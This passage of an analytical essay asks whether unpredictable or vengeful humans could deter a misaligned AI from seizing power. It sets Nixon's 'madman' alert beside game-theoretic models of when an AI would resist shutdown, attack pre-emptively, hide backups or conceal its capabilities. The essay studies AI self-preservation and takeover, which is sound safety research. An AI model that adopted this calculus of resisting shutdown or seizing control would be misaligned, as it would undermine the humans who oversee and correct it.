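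*Nixon's Nuclear Ploy* (Burr and Kimball, 2002) describes the alert from declassified documents. For nearly three weeks, American bombers stood at higher readiness, more missile submarines put to sea, and warships manoeuvred from the Atlantic to the Sea of Japan. Late in the month, the air force ordered bombers carrying nuclear weapons to fly circuits over eastern Alaska. The alert was supposed to be visible to Soviet intelligence without alarming it, but hidden from the American public and America's allies. The commanders in charge did not know its purpose.

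The alert did not change Moscow's position or give Nixon any leverage over Hanoi. Seitz and Talmadge (2020) report in *The Predictable Hazards of Unpredictability* that Soviet policymakers later said they had seen American forces changing their status but had no idea why. Strategic Air Command had relaxed some of its safety rules for the alert, and one nuclear-armed B-52 came close to an accident.

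Historians still disagree about what Nixon intended. The Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery* (2011) reports that State Department historians found "no definitive explanation" in the records. Another theory is that Nixon wanted to discourage a Soviet attack on China. But Haldeman's diary supports the Vietnam explanation quite directly. On 17 October, during the alert, Haldeman recorded Kissinger saying he had "signal-type activity" going on around the world to jar the Soviets and the North Vietnamese.

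The signal also passed through a large organisation. Sagan and Suri found in *The Madman Nuclear Alert* that officials fought some of the president's orders and ignored or only partly carried out others, while commanders carried out some more vigorously because doing so suited their own organisations. The actions the Soviets could see therefore reflected both Nixon's message and the habits of the American military.

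The episode is better evidence of how hard it is to signal madness than of whether a leader gets his way once people believe he is mad. Nixon kept the alert secret to avoid an outcry at home, but the secrecy also hid its meaning from the Soviets, who never understood that they were supposed to think he was mad. The Los Angeles Times' *Nixon Ordered Secret Nuclear Alert Amid Vietnam War* adds that Moscow may have had less influence over Hanoi than Nixon thought, in which case even a frightened Kremlin could not have given him what he wanted.

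### Mad about one thing or mad about everything

McManus argues that the question of whether madness helps is too broad, and distinguishes kinds of madness in two ways. The first is whether a leader seems to weigh consequences, but with extreme preferences, or seems not to weigh them at all. The second is whether the madness applies to everything or only to certain issues or provocations. McManus predicts the effect of each combination and illustrates it with a case.

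| | Confined to certain issues or provocations | Applies to everything |
|---|---|---|
| **Calculates, with extreme preferences** | Helpful (Hitler over the Sudetenland, 1938) | Harmful (Saddam Hussein against the George W. Bush administration) |
| **Acts on anger or impulse** | Potentially helpful (Khrushchev over Berlin) | Harmful (Qaddafi against the Reagan administration) |

In 1938 Hitler demanded the Sudetenland, a part of Czechoslovakia where many ethnic Germans lived. The British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, privately called him "half mad", but told his cabinet after meeting him that he showed "no signs of insanity". In McManus's reading, British officials thought Hitler would accept almost any loss to unite Germans in one country, and believed or hoped that this was all he wanted, so they thought they could keep the peace by giving way. They lost that hope when he took most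 of the rest of the Czech lands the following March, and Britain promised to defend Poland.

The American governments that faced Qaddafi and Saddam Hussein concluded that concessions would not bring peace, and attacked. The United States was also far stronger than Libya or Iraq, as McManus acknowledges, so we cannot tell from these cases how much the leaders' reputations mattered.

Khrushchev's threats over Berlin worked less well than Hitler's. In 1958 he gave the Western powers six months to accept a new status for the city. The British foreign secretary thought him "a madman like Hitler", and the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, expected "irrational acts". But Nixon met him in Moscow and decided his table-pounding was for show. Seitz and Talmadge report that Western leaders eventually dismissed the threats because they could not believe he would deliberately start a nuclear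 war over Berlin while the United States had the stronger arsenal. Khrushchev had also moved missiles to bases near Berlin to intimidate Washington, but American intelligence largely missed them.

If McManus is right, the most useful kind of madness is almost entirely predictable. A leader with an extreme preference about one issue will almost certainly fight over it and can be trusted to leave other things alone. A determined opponent has some reason to risk provoking a leader who only might retaliate. Sandeep Baliga, a game theorist who mostly rejects the madman theory, makes a related point in Kellogg Insight's *Is an Unpredictable Leader Good for National Security?*, which credits Schelling with seeing that consistent behaviour deters better than a reputation for unpredictability.

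### Statistics and experiments

Case studies of a few famous leaders can't settle the matter, so McManus later tested the theory on a large number of cases. *Crazy like a Fox?* measures each leader's reputation for madness from news reports and compares it with what happened to the leader's country. A reputation for madness made general deterrence (preventing disputes from starting) more likely to fail. Once a crisis had begun, the reputation rarely helped.

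The finding on general deterrence matters more for the question about AI, because humans want to prevent a confrontation, not just do well in one. It is also easier to explain another way. Journalists may call a leader mad because he keeps getting into conflicts, in which case the reputation would be a result of the conflicts as well as a possible cause. Separately, Campbell-Seremetis objects that news reports may not match what foreign decision-makers privately believe.

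An earlier analysis by McManus, Gerard and colleagues (2017) also suggested that seeming mad may make it harder for leaders to get what they want. In *Crazy Like a Fox?*, a talk on later work that includes a survey experiment, McManus (2025) offers the explanation that perceived madness makes threats more credible but makes it harder to promise peace, especially when the reputation for madness is very strong.

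In experiments, the researcher decides which leader seems mad, so the reputation can't be a result of past conflicts. Schwartz (2023), in *Madman or Mad Genius?*, ran five survey experiments and found clearer support for the madman theory than most earlier studies had. Seeming mad gave a leader limited advantages in bargaining with foreign adversaries, but it also reduced the leader's support at home, which could cancel those advantages. Survey respondents may not react as governments in a crisis would, and it is easier to tell a respondent that a leader seems mad than to convince a foreign intelligence service.

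Campbell-Seremetis concludes, more harshly, that leaders who seem irrational attract threats and force and do worse in negotiations. The dissertation combines survey experiments, including one about North Korea, with a study of the Korean War. During that war, American officials saw China as irrational and the Soviet Union as reasonable, and treated them differently.

### The case for acting mad

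Defenders of the strategy can reasonably object that the historical record consists largely of bad attempts. Nixon was a calculating politician pretending to be irrational, and he hid the performance from most of its audience. He also tried it because he was desperate to end a war that ordinary pressure had not ended. If leaders try the strategy mainly when they are already losing, its failures are weaker evidence against it than they seem.

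Nixon and Khrushchev were also trying to make opponents change course, which is usually harder than persuading them to leave things as they are. A threat meant to deter an AI takeover would defend the status quo, and would concern something humans care about more than almost anything else.

Some theoretical and psychological research supports the defenders. McManus cites a model by Acharya and Grillo in which a rational leader can sometimes get a better deal by imitating a "crazy" one, who makes unreasonable demands and always picks the most aggressive option. McManus also cites laboratory studies in which negotiators won concessions by showing anger or switching unpredictably between emotions. These results fit Schwartz's finding of a limited advantage.

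Donald Trump's 2025 tariffs offer evidence for both sides of the argument. During an earlier trade dispute with South Korea, Trump told his negotiator to say that "this guy's so crazy he could pull out any minute". Responsible Statecraft's *The hidden costs of Trump's 'madman' approach to tariffs* grants that the tariff threats had some effect, since the European Union, Vietnam and Israel offered to lower trade barriers and Britain made a limited deal. But the American public and businesses reacted badly, and Trump paused the tariffs for 90 days before striking any deals. This may have shown that he was less crazy than he wanted others to think, which a player in Kreps and Wilson's game must never reveal.

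Seeming erratic might do a leader less political harm at home in a confrontation with an AI. Voters who dislike an erratic president in a trade dispute could feel differently about one who refused to give in to a machine. But a country's allies would share the danger and might try to restrain it. In 1950, after President Truman said publicly that he had not ruled out using nuclear weapons in Korea, the British prime minister flew to Washington and obtained a promise that Britain would be consulted first. An AI could expect neighbouring countries to put similar pressure on any government that threatened to wreck infrastructure they also used.

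An essay in Asia Times argues that Nixon's pose could work only as an exception in an American system that normally looked controlled, a condition that defenders should probably accept. By 2026 that contrast had faded. The Washington Examiner's August opinion piece *Trump walks a fine line between madness and the madman theory* (2026) observes that Trump was using the method openly and regularly against Iran, whereas Nixon had used it selectively and in secret.

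### What carries over to an AI

Humans would not have to pretend to be vengeful. In the ultimatum game, which economists have run many times since the early 1980s, one player proposes how to split some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. People often reject low offers, giving up money to punish a stranger they think has treated them unfairly. Four studies by the political scientist Kertzer and co-authors suggest that people retaliate intuitively. The studies include an experiment under time pressure and an analysis of what American officials wrote and said during the Cold War.

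An AI trained on a large amount of human writing would have read about many feuds, reprisals and wars of revenge, so it would have good reason to put the chance that humans are vengeful well above the 1% in the reputation example. In the first worked example, where the AI had a 70% chance of success, a chance of retaliation above about 18% was enough to deter it. Such an AI might well believe the chance is that high.

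The same writing also contains many examples of people giving in. Denmark surrendered to Germany within hours in 1940, and Japan surrendered in 1945 although its government had been preparing the population to fight to the end. Kertzer and co-authors also found that careful, analytical thought tends to lead people towards diplomacy, so anger may have less influence on a decision that takes weeks and passes through several committees. Most angry people also have no means of hurting an AI, so deterrence depends on the temper of the few who could shut down a power grid or bomb a data centre, and on whether others would stop them. In Trump's first term, his chief economic adviser reportedly prevented the withdrawal from the South Korean trade deal by taking the letter off the president's desk.

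Feigned madness looks much less promising. Seitz and Talmadge argue that leaders acquire their reputations early and cannot become madmen overnight. The Soviets had watched Nixon for years, and one Soviet official remarked that he "used to exaggerate his intentions regularly". An AI might have far more evidence, including speeches, memoirs and the literature on pretending to be mad. If humans published a plan to feign irrationality towards AI, it could end up in the training data. If they kept the plan secret, they would still have to make the threat known while hiding the pretence, as Nixon had to.

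Observers can also disagree about the same evidence. South Korea's president took North Korea's behaviour as a sign that Kim Jong-un's mental state was "uncontrollable", while others concluded the opposite, according to an essay from the scholarly forum H-Diplo. An AI might do no better at judging a leader it knew only from public appearances. But this uncertainty would be about one person and would have to be re-established with each new president or chief executive, whereas the chain store in the reputation models has the same owner in every town.

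An AI is therefore most likely to believe a threat that is sincere and limited to a single issue. Humans might really prefer losing their power grid to living under an AI's control, and they could show this by putting people who have long held that view in charge of the response. Many others would find these people extreme, but they would be predictable, and their anger would have a definite trigger. It would be much harder to convince an AI that the board of a technology company would destroy its own data centres out of spite.

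## When erratic humans make compliance less attractive

People who are quick to retaliate may also shut down an obedient AI by mistake. In the first worked example, a 10% chance of destruction while complying was enough to make the AI attack. That example involved a single decision, but an AI that expects to run for years would face the same risk repeatedly. Saklakov models how such a risk builds up.

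### Saklakov's model

In the model, the AI earns a reward of 1 in each period it keeps running. While humans control it, they shut it down permanently with probability p in each period. (Earlier, p stood for the chance of success.) The AI discounts future rewards by a factor γ per period, where γ is between 0 and 1 and is close to 1 for a patient agent.

The AI can also confront humans. It then loses the current period's reward and a further one-time amount C, but it receives a reward of 1 in every later period with no risk of shutdown.

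Complying brings 1 now, γ(1 − p) on average in the next period, γ²(1 − p)² in the one after that, and so on. The series adds up to

1 / (1 − γ(1 − p))

Confronting humans at once is worth

γ / (1 − γ) − C

The AI therefore confronts them if the cost is below

C* = γ / (1 − γ) − 1 / (1 − γ(1 − p))

In Saklakov's main example, γ is 0.99 and p is 1%. Complying is worth 1/(1 − 0.9801), or 50.25, and a takeover is worth 99 before its cost. The threshold is the difference, 48.75, so this AI would give up almost 49 periods' worth of reward to get rid of a 1% risk.

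The AI would accept such a large loss because the risk of shutdown recurs in every period. Complying would be worth 100 if humans never shut the AI down, so a 1% risk halves its value. This happens whenever the risk per period is about equal to the AI's discount rate, which here is also 1%. An AI that cared less about the future would accept a much smaller loss to confront humans. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a 10% risk, the threshold is 3.74. With a discount factor of 0.5, the AI would not confront humans even if it lost nothing by doing so and they had a 50% chance of shutting it down in each period.

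Saklakov also makes a broader claim, that a misaligned AI would almost always gain by confronting humans. The claim rests on a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues that, in a wide class of decision problems, the best policy for most goals avoids shutdown. But an AI can prefer to avoid shutdown and still accept some risk of it when confrontation would be worse. In one of Saklakov's examples, an AI with a discount factor of 0.9 accepts a 10% risk of shutdown because confrontation carries a penalty of 5. The thresholds for when an AI would confront humans are therefore more informative than the general claim.

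### Adding a chance of failure

Saklakov describes p as the chance that humans attempt a shutdown when they feel threatened or see misbehaviour. If they reacted only to real misbehaviour, a complying AI would face no risk and have no reason to confront them, since complying would be worth 100 and a takeover at most 99. In the equations, however, p is a fixed number that applies even to an AI that has done nothing wrong. Raising it therefore lowers the value of complying and leaves the value of a takeover unchanged. At a risk of 10% per period, the AI would give up almost 90 in value to escape.

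This is only half of what human unpredictability might do, because erratic humans could also make a takeover more dangerous. Saklakov leaves that out by assuming certain success. The following extension, which is not in Saklakov's paper, puts it back. Suppose the attempt fails with probability ρ and that failure leaves the AI with nothing. The AI pays C either way. It complies when

1 / (1 − γ(1 − p)) > (1 − ρ)γ / (1 − γ) − C

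The table uses a discount factor of 0.99, and the last two columns assume a cost of 1. The final column also changes the AI's potential gain, assuming that control would raise its reward per period by two-thirds, as in the first worked example (from 60 to 100).

| Shutdown risk per period | Value of complying | Most the AI would pay for a certain takeover | Chance of failure needed to deter it | Chance needed if control also raises its reward |
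|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | Nothing | 0% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 91.0 | 8.0 | 7% | 44% |
| 1% | 50.3 | 48.7 | 48% | 69% |
| 10% | 9.2 | 89.8 | 90% | 94% |

If the risk of an undeserved shutdown doubled from 0.1% to 0.2% per period, the chance of failure needed to deter the AI from attempting a takeover would rise from about 7% to about 15%. An extra tenth of a percentage point of shutdown risk therefore cancels out between seven and eight points of extra risk that the takeover fails. The effect is this large because the AI risks a failed takeover only once but risks an undeserved shutdown for as long as it complies.

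Jumpier overseers can make an AI more dangerous even if they stop a larger share of takeover attempts. Suppose calm overseers have a 0.1% chance per period of shutting down an innocent AI and would stop 20% of takeover attempts. Jumpier overseers would stop 40% of attempts, but their chance of a false alarm is 1% per period. Under the calm overseers, complying is worth 91 to the AI and an attempt is worth 78, so it complies. Under the jumpy ones, complying is worth 50 and an attempt is worth 58, so it attempts a takeover.

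The extension keeps one of Saklakov's assumptions, that a successful takeover ends all danger from humans. If humans remained just as likely to destroy the AI afterwards, taking over would make it no safer. Deterrence in this model therefore depends a good deal on whether humans could remain a danger to the AI after losing control.

### Does the model make conflict inevitable?

So far humans have been a fixed hazard. Saklakov also considers a game in which they choose whether to trust the AI or pre-emptively shut it down, while the AI chooses whether to cooperate or fight. An equilibrium is a pair of choices in which neither side could do better by changing only its own. Saklakov's main theorem is that a peaceful equilibrium exists only if the AI would lose by confronting humans.

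Saklakov gives most of the payoffs in words.

| | AI cooperates | AI fights |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans trust** | High for both | Very low for humans; the AI gets the value of a takeover |
| **Humans pre-empt** | Moderate for humans; zero for the AI | Low for both |

Part of the argument is that pre-empting is humans' dominant strategy, meaning it is better for them whatever the AI does. This does not follow from the table, in which pre-empting is better only if the AI fights. If the AI cooperates, humans get more by trusting it.

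Despite the error, peace is still not an equilibrium when the AI would strictly gain from a takeover, because the AI would betray humans who trusted it. The error matters when the AI would gain exactly nothing. Trust and cooperation are then an equilibrium, since neither side does better by switching, but the theorem rules this out.

Conflict is also less certain than the theorem suggests if the AI would rather be shut down quietly than fight humans who strike first. In that case no pair of fixed choices is stable. The AI would cooperate if it expected humans to pre-empt it, but humans would trust an AI they expected to cooperate, and the AI would then betray them. Each side therefore has to act unpredictably. Suppose humans value peace at 100, shutting down a cooperative AI at 60, open conflict at 20 and betrayal at 0. The AI values cooperation at 50 and a takeover at 98, roughly as in Saklakov's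 main example, and open conflict at −20. Humans then pre-empt about 70% of the time and the AI fights two-thirds of the time. The two sides end up at peace only about 10% of the time, so being truly unpredictable does these humans little good.

A deeper problem is that Saklakov holds p fixed when calculating the AI's incentive, so even humans who have chosen to trust the AI keep shutting it down at the usual rate. If trust meant leaving a compliant AI alone, complying would be worth 100 and the AI would have no reason to fight. Trust and cooperation would then be an equilibrium in Saklakov's main example, despite the theorem. This assumes the AI wants nothing from a takeover except safety. An AI that would also gain two-thirds more reward would still attack trusting humans unless its chance of failing was at least 39%.

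The theorem also assumes common knowledge of incentives, meaning that each side knows the other's incentives, knows that the other knows its own, and so on. But Saklakov argues later in the paper that checking an AI's incentive to confront humans may be computationally intractable. If so, the two sides would have to act on guesses about each other and could fight even if both guesses were wrong.

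### Reciprocal fear

Schelling described this danger in a chapter on surprise attack in *The Strategy of Conflict*. A householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, or that the householder thinks the burglar is about to shoot, and either belief would give him a reason to fire first.

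Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) apply the idea to humans and AI in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They argue that humans could stop an AI only before it became superintelligent. Humans might therefore fear that an AI was about to become too powerful to stop, while the AI expected them to try to shut it down. Both could have a reason to strike first even if both preferred to cooperate. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma, in which the steps one side takes to protect itself make the other side less safe.

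A small increase in the number of erratic people can set off such a spiral. Suppose an AI prefers peace and would attack only if it thought a human attack was more than one-third likely. It doesn't know who will be in charge of the human response. There is a 10% chance that this person is erratic and will attack whatever happens, a 20% chance that they are nervous and will attack if they see at least a 10% risk of being attacked, and a 70% chance that they are calm. Humans think there is a 15% chance that the AI is hostile and will attack regardless, so a nervous person would attack. The peaceful AI can work this out, but it puts the total chance of a human attack at only 30%, so it holds back.

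If the chance that the people in charge are erratic rises to 20% and the chance that they are calm falls to 60%, the AI sees a 40% chance of being attacked, so it attacks first. Calm people who follow the same reasoning know that even a peaceful AI will now attack, so they attack too. The chance of peace falls from about 60% in the first case to zero, even though the people in charge are probably calm and the AI is probably peaceful.

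The AI in this example would gain nothing by conquering peaceful humans. It attacks because it fears them, so a more frightening human reputation would only make it more willing to attack.

### War as a failure of bargaining

Two sides that want the same resources have a reason to avoid war, since fighting destroys some of what they are fighting over. In a 1995 article, the political scientist James Fearon asked why they don't agree to divide the resources according to the likely result of a war and avoid the losses of fighting it. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies Fearon's bargaining model to AIs roughly as powerful as humanity.

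The two sides share a pot worth 1. If they fight, the winner takes the whole pot, minus whatever the war destroys. In one of Goldstein's examples, each side has a 50% chance of winning and war would destroy 20% of the pot, so fighting is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to each side. Any division that gives the AI between 0.4 and 0.6 leaves both sides better off than war.

The width of this range always equals the share that war would destroy. If humans were ready to destroy half the pot, the AI could accept any share above 0.25 and humans could concede any share up to 0.75. The model therefore somewhat supports the hope that destructive humans are safer to have around, provided they destroy things only in a war.

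In Fearon's account, bargaining can fail because the sides disagree about who would win. Suppose the AI thinks it has a 75% chance of winning and humans think they have a 65% chance. If war would destroy 20% of the pot, the AI wants at least 0.60 of it and humans want at least 0.52, which add up to more than the whole pot. If war would destroy half the pot, their minimum demands would fall to about 0.38 and 0.33, and a deal would be possible again. Greater destruction can therefore offset substantial overconfidence.

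Goldstein expects humans and AIs to disagree unusually widely about who would win a conflict, because scores on capability tests do not translate into chances of victory and the fighting might be over computer networks rather than territory. Many people may also assume that AIs will always be docile, and so put humans' chance of winning near 100% and see no reason to bargain.

Unpredictable humans would make this problem worse on the AI's side, since it could easily underestimate how hard they would fight. Fearon pointed out that each side also has a reason to bluff about its strength, and humans with a reputation for bluffing would find it harder to convince the AI when they were telling the truth.

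The other obstacle is a commitment problem, in which both sides would gain from a deal but cannot trust each other to keep it. Goldstein thinks the main cause would be a shift in power. AIs are likely to become more capable, so they may later be able to renegotiate any deal they made while they were weak.

This could make humans attack. Suppose an AI has a 30% chance of winning a war today and would have an 80% chance later. There are six rounds, the present one and five later ones, each worth 1. A war destroys 20% of everything, and whoever wins a war today keeps what is left of all six rounds. For humans, attacking now is worth 0.7 × 0.8 × 6, or 3.36. If they wait, the most they can get is all of this round and 0.36 of each later one, because a stronger AI would go to war rather than accept less than 0.64 (0.8 × 0.8). That adds up to 2.8, so they attack.

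Both sides would be better off if the AI could bind itself to an even split in every later round. Humans would get 3.5, and the AI would get 2.5 instead of the 1.44 it could expect from a war today. But even if the AI offered this deal sincerely, humans would still need to know what would make it keep the deal.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* reaches a similar result about halting AI development. Humans halt it when they expect the terms a more powerful AI would later insist on to leave them worse off than halting, even if a different division would have been better for both sides. A credible promise by the AI would prevent these wasteful halts. But the promise would have to bind an AI that might one day outthink whoever enforced it, so the paper recommends building such commitments while humans can still stop the transition.

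In these arguments, humans may attack an AI for good strategic reasons. For the AI, this is another unconditional risk. Behaving well can't remove it, because the problem is the AI's future power, not its conduct. Israel acted on such reasoning in 1981, when it bombed an Iraqi reactor to stop Iraq from developing nuclear weapons, which would have shifted the balance of power between them.

A human off-switch makes the bargaining harder still. Goldstein points out that an AI that accepts one becomes weaker and can expect worse terms in every later negotiation. Granting the AI a limited right to improve itself would make it stronger in later negotiations. Settling either issue would therefore change the balance of power that any settlement depends on.

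### Offering the AI something to lose

If the AI attacks because it is in danger even when it complies, the natural response is to reduce that danger. Humans could promise to leave a compliant AI alone, write down what would count as a violation, and retaliate only against violations. In the extended model, an AI that would gain only safety from a takeover does not need to be deterred once the shutdown risk reaches zero.

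However, Salib and Goldstein observe that companies currently own their AI systems and may legally delete or retrain them as they like. A company has reason to replace a misaligned system with one that serves it better. The misaligned AI therefore expects to lose everything even if it behaves, so threatening to punish it for misbehaviour does not deter it further. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a cost of 1, an AI that was certain to be shut down after the current period would attack unless its chance of failure was above 98%.

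In Salib and Goldstein's model, humans and an AI each get a payoff of 3,000 if neither attacks. A side that attacks alone gets 5,000 and its victim gets nothing, and if both attack, each gets 1,000. In this prisoner's dilemma, the AI would attack even humans it trusted completely, because it wants their resources as well as its own safety. Salib and Goldstein accept that other games might describe the situation better, including one in which each side prefers peace as long as it expects peace from the other. The choice of game matters because promises of good treatment can solve the second kind but are not enough in a prisoner's dilemma.

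Salib and Goldstein doubt that a simple right not to be shut down would work. In one version of their model it does, because humans still exploit the AI but treat it well enough (1,500 for the AI, 3,500 for humans) that it prefers to obey. But this result is fragile. If a successful attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no split could give the AI more than the 1,000 it gets from fighting and humans more than the 3,000 they get from leaving it alone. Humans would also have to give something up each time they honoured the right, so the AI would have reason to expect them to break their word when the sacrifice became large.

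The property and contract rights they favour instead would work through many small bargains. A contract to exchange computing power for a new vaccine, for example, benefits both sides and is small enough for ordinary courts to handle. A treaty in which humans and AIs promised not to destroy each other would be worthless, because after a breach there might be no court left to enforce it. In the model, each exchange gives each side a payoff of 3, so after 1,667 exchanges a side has gained more from peaceful trade than the 5,000 it would get from a successful attack.

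That count gives an exchange in the distant future the same value as one today. With a discount factor of 0.99, an endless series of exchanges would be worth only 300. Even a perfectly patient AI would value the series at less than 5,000 if each exchange carried more than a 0.06% chance that humans would seize its property or shut it down. Salib and Goldstein say that their exact payoffs do not matter, and neither do these thresholds. But trade is valuable because it lasts a long time, so its value is very sensitive to the chance that somebody will end it on a whim.

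Trade does not remove the fear of surprise attack either. In the final version of their model, a side that expects to be attacked still gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading, so war remains an equilibrium alongside peace. Contract rights are still an improvement, because attacking is no longer always the better choice, and each side would rather trade if it trusts the other to do the same. This makes the humans' reputation for restraint more important.

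*How to Count AIs* (2026) considers the objection that "A-corps", a proposed legal form that would let AIs hold assets, would give an AI wealth that helps it prepare for a takeover. It answers that misaligned AIs would try to acquire resources anyway, in ways that are harder to see, and that courts could confiscate the assets of an A-corp that misbehaved. A-corps that profited from trade would also have their own reasons to stop rogue AIs. Confiscation is a conditional punishment, since a well-behaved AI keeps its property, but it is no longer conditional if governments confiscate property in a panic.

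### What predictable rules could do, and where they fail

Humans could lower the unconditional risk without granting AIs legal rights by making shutdowns reversible. Suppose false alarms have a probability of 1% per period, but after nine in ten of them humans investigate and restart the AI with its goals unchanged. If the interruptions are short, the risk of permanent shutdown falls to about 0.1%. In the extended model, the chance of failure needed to deter the AI then drops from 48% to 7%. Humans would still be able to stop the AI at any time.

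Humans could also publish in advance how they would respond to particular acts. Goldstein revives the physicist Leo Szilard's 1955 suggestion for nuclear war, a "price list" that would set out the penalty for each kind of attack. Against an AI, the list might match each human city with a cluster of computers. Goldstein wants the list to keep a war limited, because humans and AIs lack most of the shared boundaries that have limited wars between states. AIs may have no civilians or territory, and their data centres may be inside human cities. A compliant AI could also learn from the list what it did not need to fear, as long as humans kept to it.

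Nobody can make such a promise for all of humanity, so small separate risks add up. If ten organisations could each shut the AI down, and each had a 0.1% chance per period of doing so without cause, the combined risk would be about 1% per period. The chance of failure needed to deter the AI from a takeover would then rise from 7% to 48%. A nervous government could also quickly undo a reputation for fairness that a company had spent years building. Reassuring the AI would therefore require limiting who could act against it, which would remove some of the independent responses that make a takeover hard to plan.

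Humans also have good reasons not to promise too much, since they may need to shut down an AI that has broken no rule if it develops a dangerous capability or new tests reveal goals they had missed. An AI that knows this will trust their assurances less. A rule of halting every AI above some level of capability would be predictable, but it would punish AIs for being capable and give them a reason to conceal their abilities. *Prudential rights for strategically capable AI* (2026) instead recommends "quasi-rights" as a precaution for AIs that can threaten or bargain, because developers who deploy such systems without credible means of controlling them would reduce the risk of conflict by treating them better.

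That advice is most convincing for an AI that mainly wants to be left running. If the AI also has much to gain from control, better treatment makes complying more attractive but may not make it more attractive than taking over. Even with no risk of shutdown, the AI in the last column of the table would comply only if a takeover attempt had at least a 39% chance of failing. Humans facing such an AI would need security and a credible threat of retaliation as well as assurance, and they could not easily tell from its behaviour which kind of AI they had.

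Assurance built on trade weakens further as AIs improve. Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to moderately powerful systems, excluding those that might need nothing from humans and have nothing to fear from attacking them. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* adds that an AI that does not care about humans and no longer depends on their work has only one reason to leave them enough to live as well as before, which is the losses they could still inflict on it. Those losses must also stay large relative to what the AI can produce. Laws could protect people for longer, but only if they were still enforced by something strong enough to restrain the AI. The paper's candidates are another AI or a constraint built into the first one.

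## What the AI stands to lose and its attitude to risk

Most of the calculations so far are for an AI that goes by average value. Randomness in itself adds nothing to a threat against such an AI, though it can make humans more willing to issue the threat. In the first worked example, a 25% chance that retaliation would cut the value of victory from 100 to 20 was enough to deter the AI. A guaranteed loss of 20 would have worked equally well, because victory is worth 80 on average either way.

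For unpredictability itself to deter, the AI would have to dislike risk, dislike not knowing the odds, or overestimate the danger.

### Disliking risk

A risk-averse agent prefers a sure outcome to a gamble with the same average value. Most people are risk-averse about large sums of money because a second million would improve their lives less than the first. Economists describe this with a utility function, which assigns a score to each amount of money or other resources. The agent picks the option with the highest average score. If the score is the square root of the amount, for example, each extra unit adds less to the score than the one before.

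Suppose an AI has 60 units of resources while it complies, would have 100 after a takeover and would have none if the takeover failed. It has a 90% chance of success. Humans could respond to a successful takeover by destroying exactly a quarter of the AI's gains, or by running a 25% risk of destroying all of them. Both responses leave the AI with 75 units on average. (The figures are again illustrative.)

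| | Complying | Takeover, certain loss of a quarter | Takeover, 25% chance of losing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Risk-neutral AI (average amount)** | 60 | 67.5 | 67.5 |
| **Risk-averse AI (average square root)** | 7.75 | 7.79 | 6.75 |

The risk-neutral AI attempts a takeover whether the punishment is certain or random. The risk-averse AI would accept the certain punishment, but the random one deters it. A risk-seeking AI would find the random punishment easier to accept than the certain one.

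Risk aversion also helps deter the AI when humans can't retaliate at all, because a takeover that might fail is already a gamble. If the takeover has a 70% chance of success, the risk-neutral AI attacks, since its expected utility is 70 from attacking and 60 from complying. The risk-averse AI complies because its expected utility is 7.75 from complying and only 7 from attacking.

But a risk-averse AI also dislikes random danger while it complies. In the last column of the table, if the chance that humans would destroy the AI even if it complied were more than about 13%, complying would score below 6.75 and the AI would attempt a takeover.

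### Not knowing the odds

Ellsberg is better known among economists for a puzzle about urns, published in 1961, than for his lectures on blackmail. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. Another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. You choose an urn, draw a ball from it, and win a prize if the ball is red. Most people choose the urn with the known mixture, and they also choose it when black is the winning colour.

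No estimate of the unknown mixture can explain both choices. Someone who thinks the unknown urn has fewer than 50 red balls should want to draw from it when black wins. People seem to dislike the lack of information itself, a preference called ambiguity aversion.

In one simple model of ambiguity aversion, the agent judges each option by the worst odds it finds plausible. Suppose the AI in the first worked example, for which complying is worth 60, thinks the chance of retaliation is between 5% and 25%. If it used the midpoint, 15%, an attempt would be worth 61.6 and it would attack. If it used the worst case, 25%, an attempt would be worth 56 and it would comply.

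Suppose the AI is also unsure whether humans would leave it alone if it complied, and puts the chance of an undeserved attack anywhere from 0% to 10%. In the worst case complying is worth only 54, so it attacks. Vague threats therefore help against an ambiguity-averse AI only if it is fairly sure how humans treat systems that comply. People who are hard to read in general would make the AI doubt both what they would do if it attacked and what they would do if it complied.

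A capable AI may not be ambiguity-averse. Ambiguity aversion violates the standard axioms of rational choice, and a series of well-chosen bets might be able to make an ambiguity-averse agent lose money for certain. An AI that reflected on this might abandon the preference.

An AI that simply overestimated human anger would hold back too, though it could just as easily underestimate it.

### What counts as a loss

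A punishment deters only if it takes away something the AI wants. Carlsmith uses "failure aversion" for how much an AI dislikes the outcomes in which it tries to seize power and fails. A failed attempt might go unnoticed, or it might lead humans to delete every copy of the AI.

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, uses the standard example of a misaligned AI that wants to make paperclips. This AI could make no paperclips while shut down, though a short shutdown would set it back only a little. Deletion would end its work for good. Retraining might be even worse for it, since humans would then have an equally capable system working towards some other goal. An AI that cared mainly about its own survival might instead prefer retraining to deletion.

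Humans could also set back the paperclip-maker by destroying its factories, without touching the AI itself. But the AI might accept deletion if another system would keep making paperclips. Threatening to delete an AI therefore relies on a guess about its goals, which may be wrong. Threatening to take away its money or computing power is more reliable because these help with almost any goal.

As Salib and Goldstein argued, an AI that expects its developer to replace it anyway has little to lose. Thornley and MacAskill add that rebellion may be the only hope an AI that wants to make paperclips has of making many. If complying were worth 5 instead of 60 in the first worked example, the AI would attempt a takeover even if humans were certain to retaliate, because the attempt would still be worth 0.7 × 20 = 14.

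### Copies and backups

How much an AI loses by being deleted depends on whether it has a backup and who controls it. If the AI has hidden a backup, deleting the original only delays the AI. If humans hold the only backup, they can make the AI's survival depend on its behaviour by promising to archive systems that comply and delete those that attack. The promise would matter more to an AI that expected humans to run the archived copy again some day.

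Copies also spread risk. Suppose the risk-averse AI in the table runs as 100 copies that share a goal, each in a different data centre and each controlling one unit after a takeover. If 100 groups of angry people each had an independent 25% chance of destroying a different copy, the AI would usually lose between 16 and 34 copies. Its average score would be 7.79, almost the same as if it were certain to lose a quarter of them, so it would attack. A single event with a 25% chance of destroying all 100 copies would still deter it. Many small, unconnected acts of revenge would therefore deter a risk-averse AI less than one shared danger, such as a war, even if the average damage is the same.

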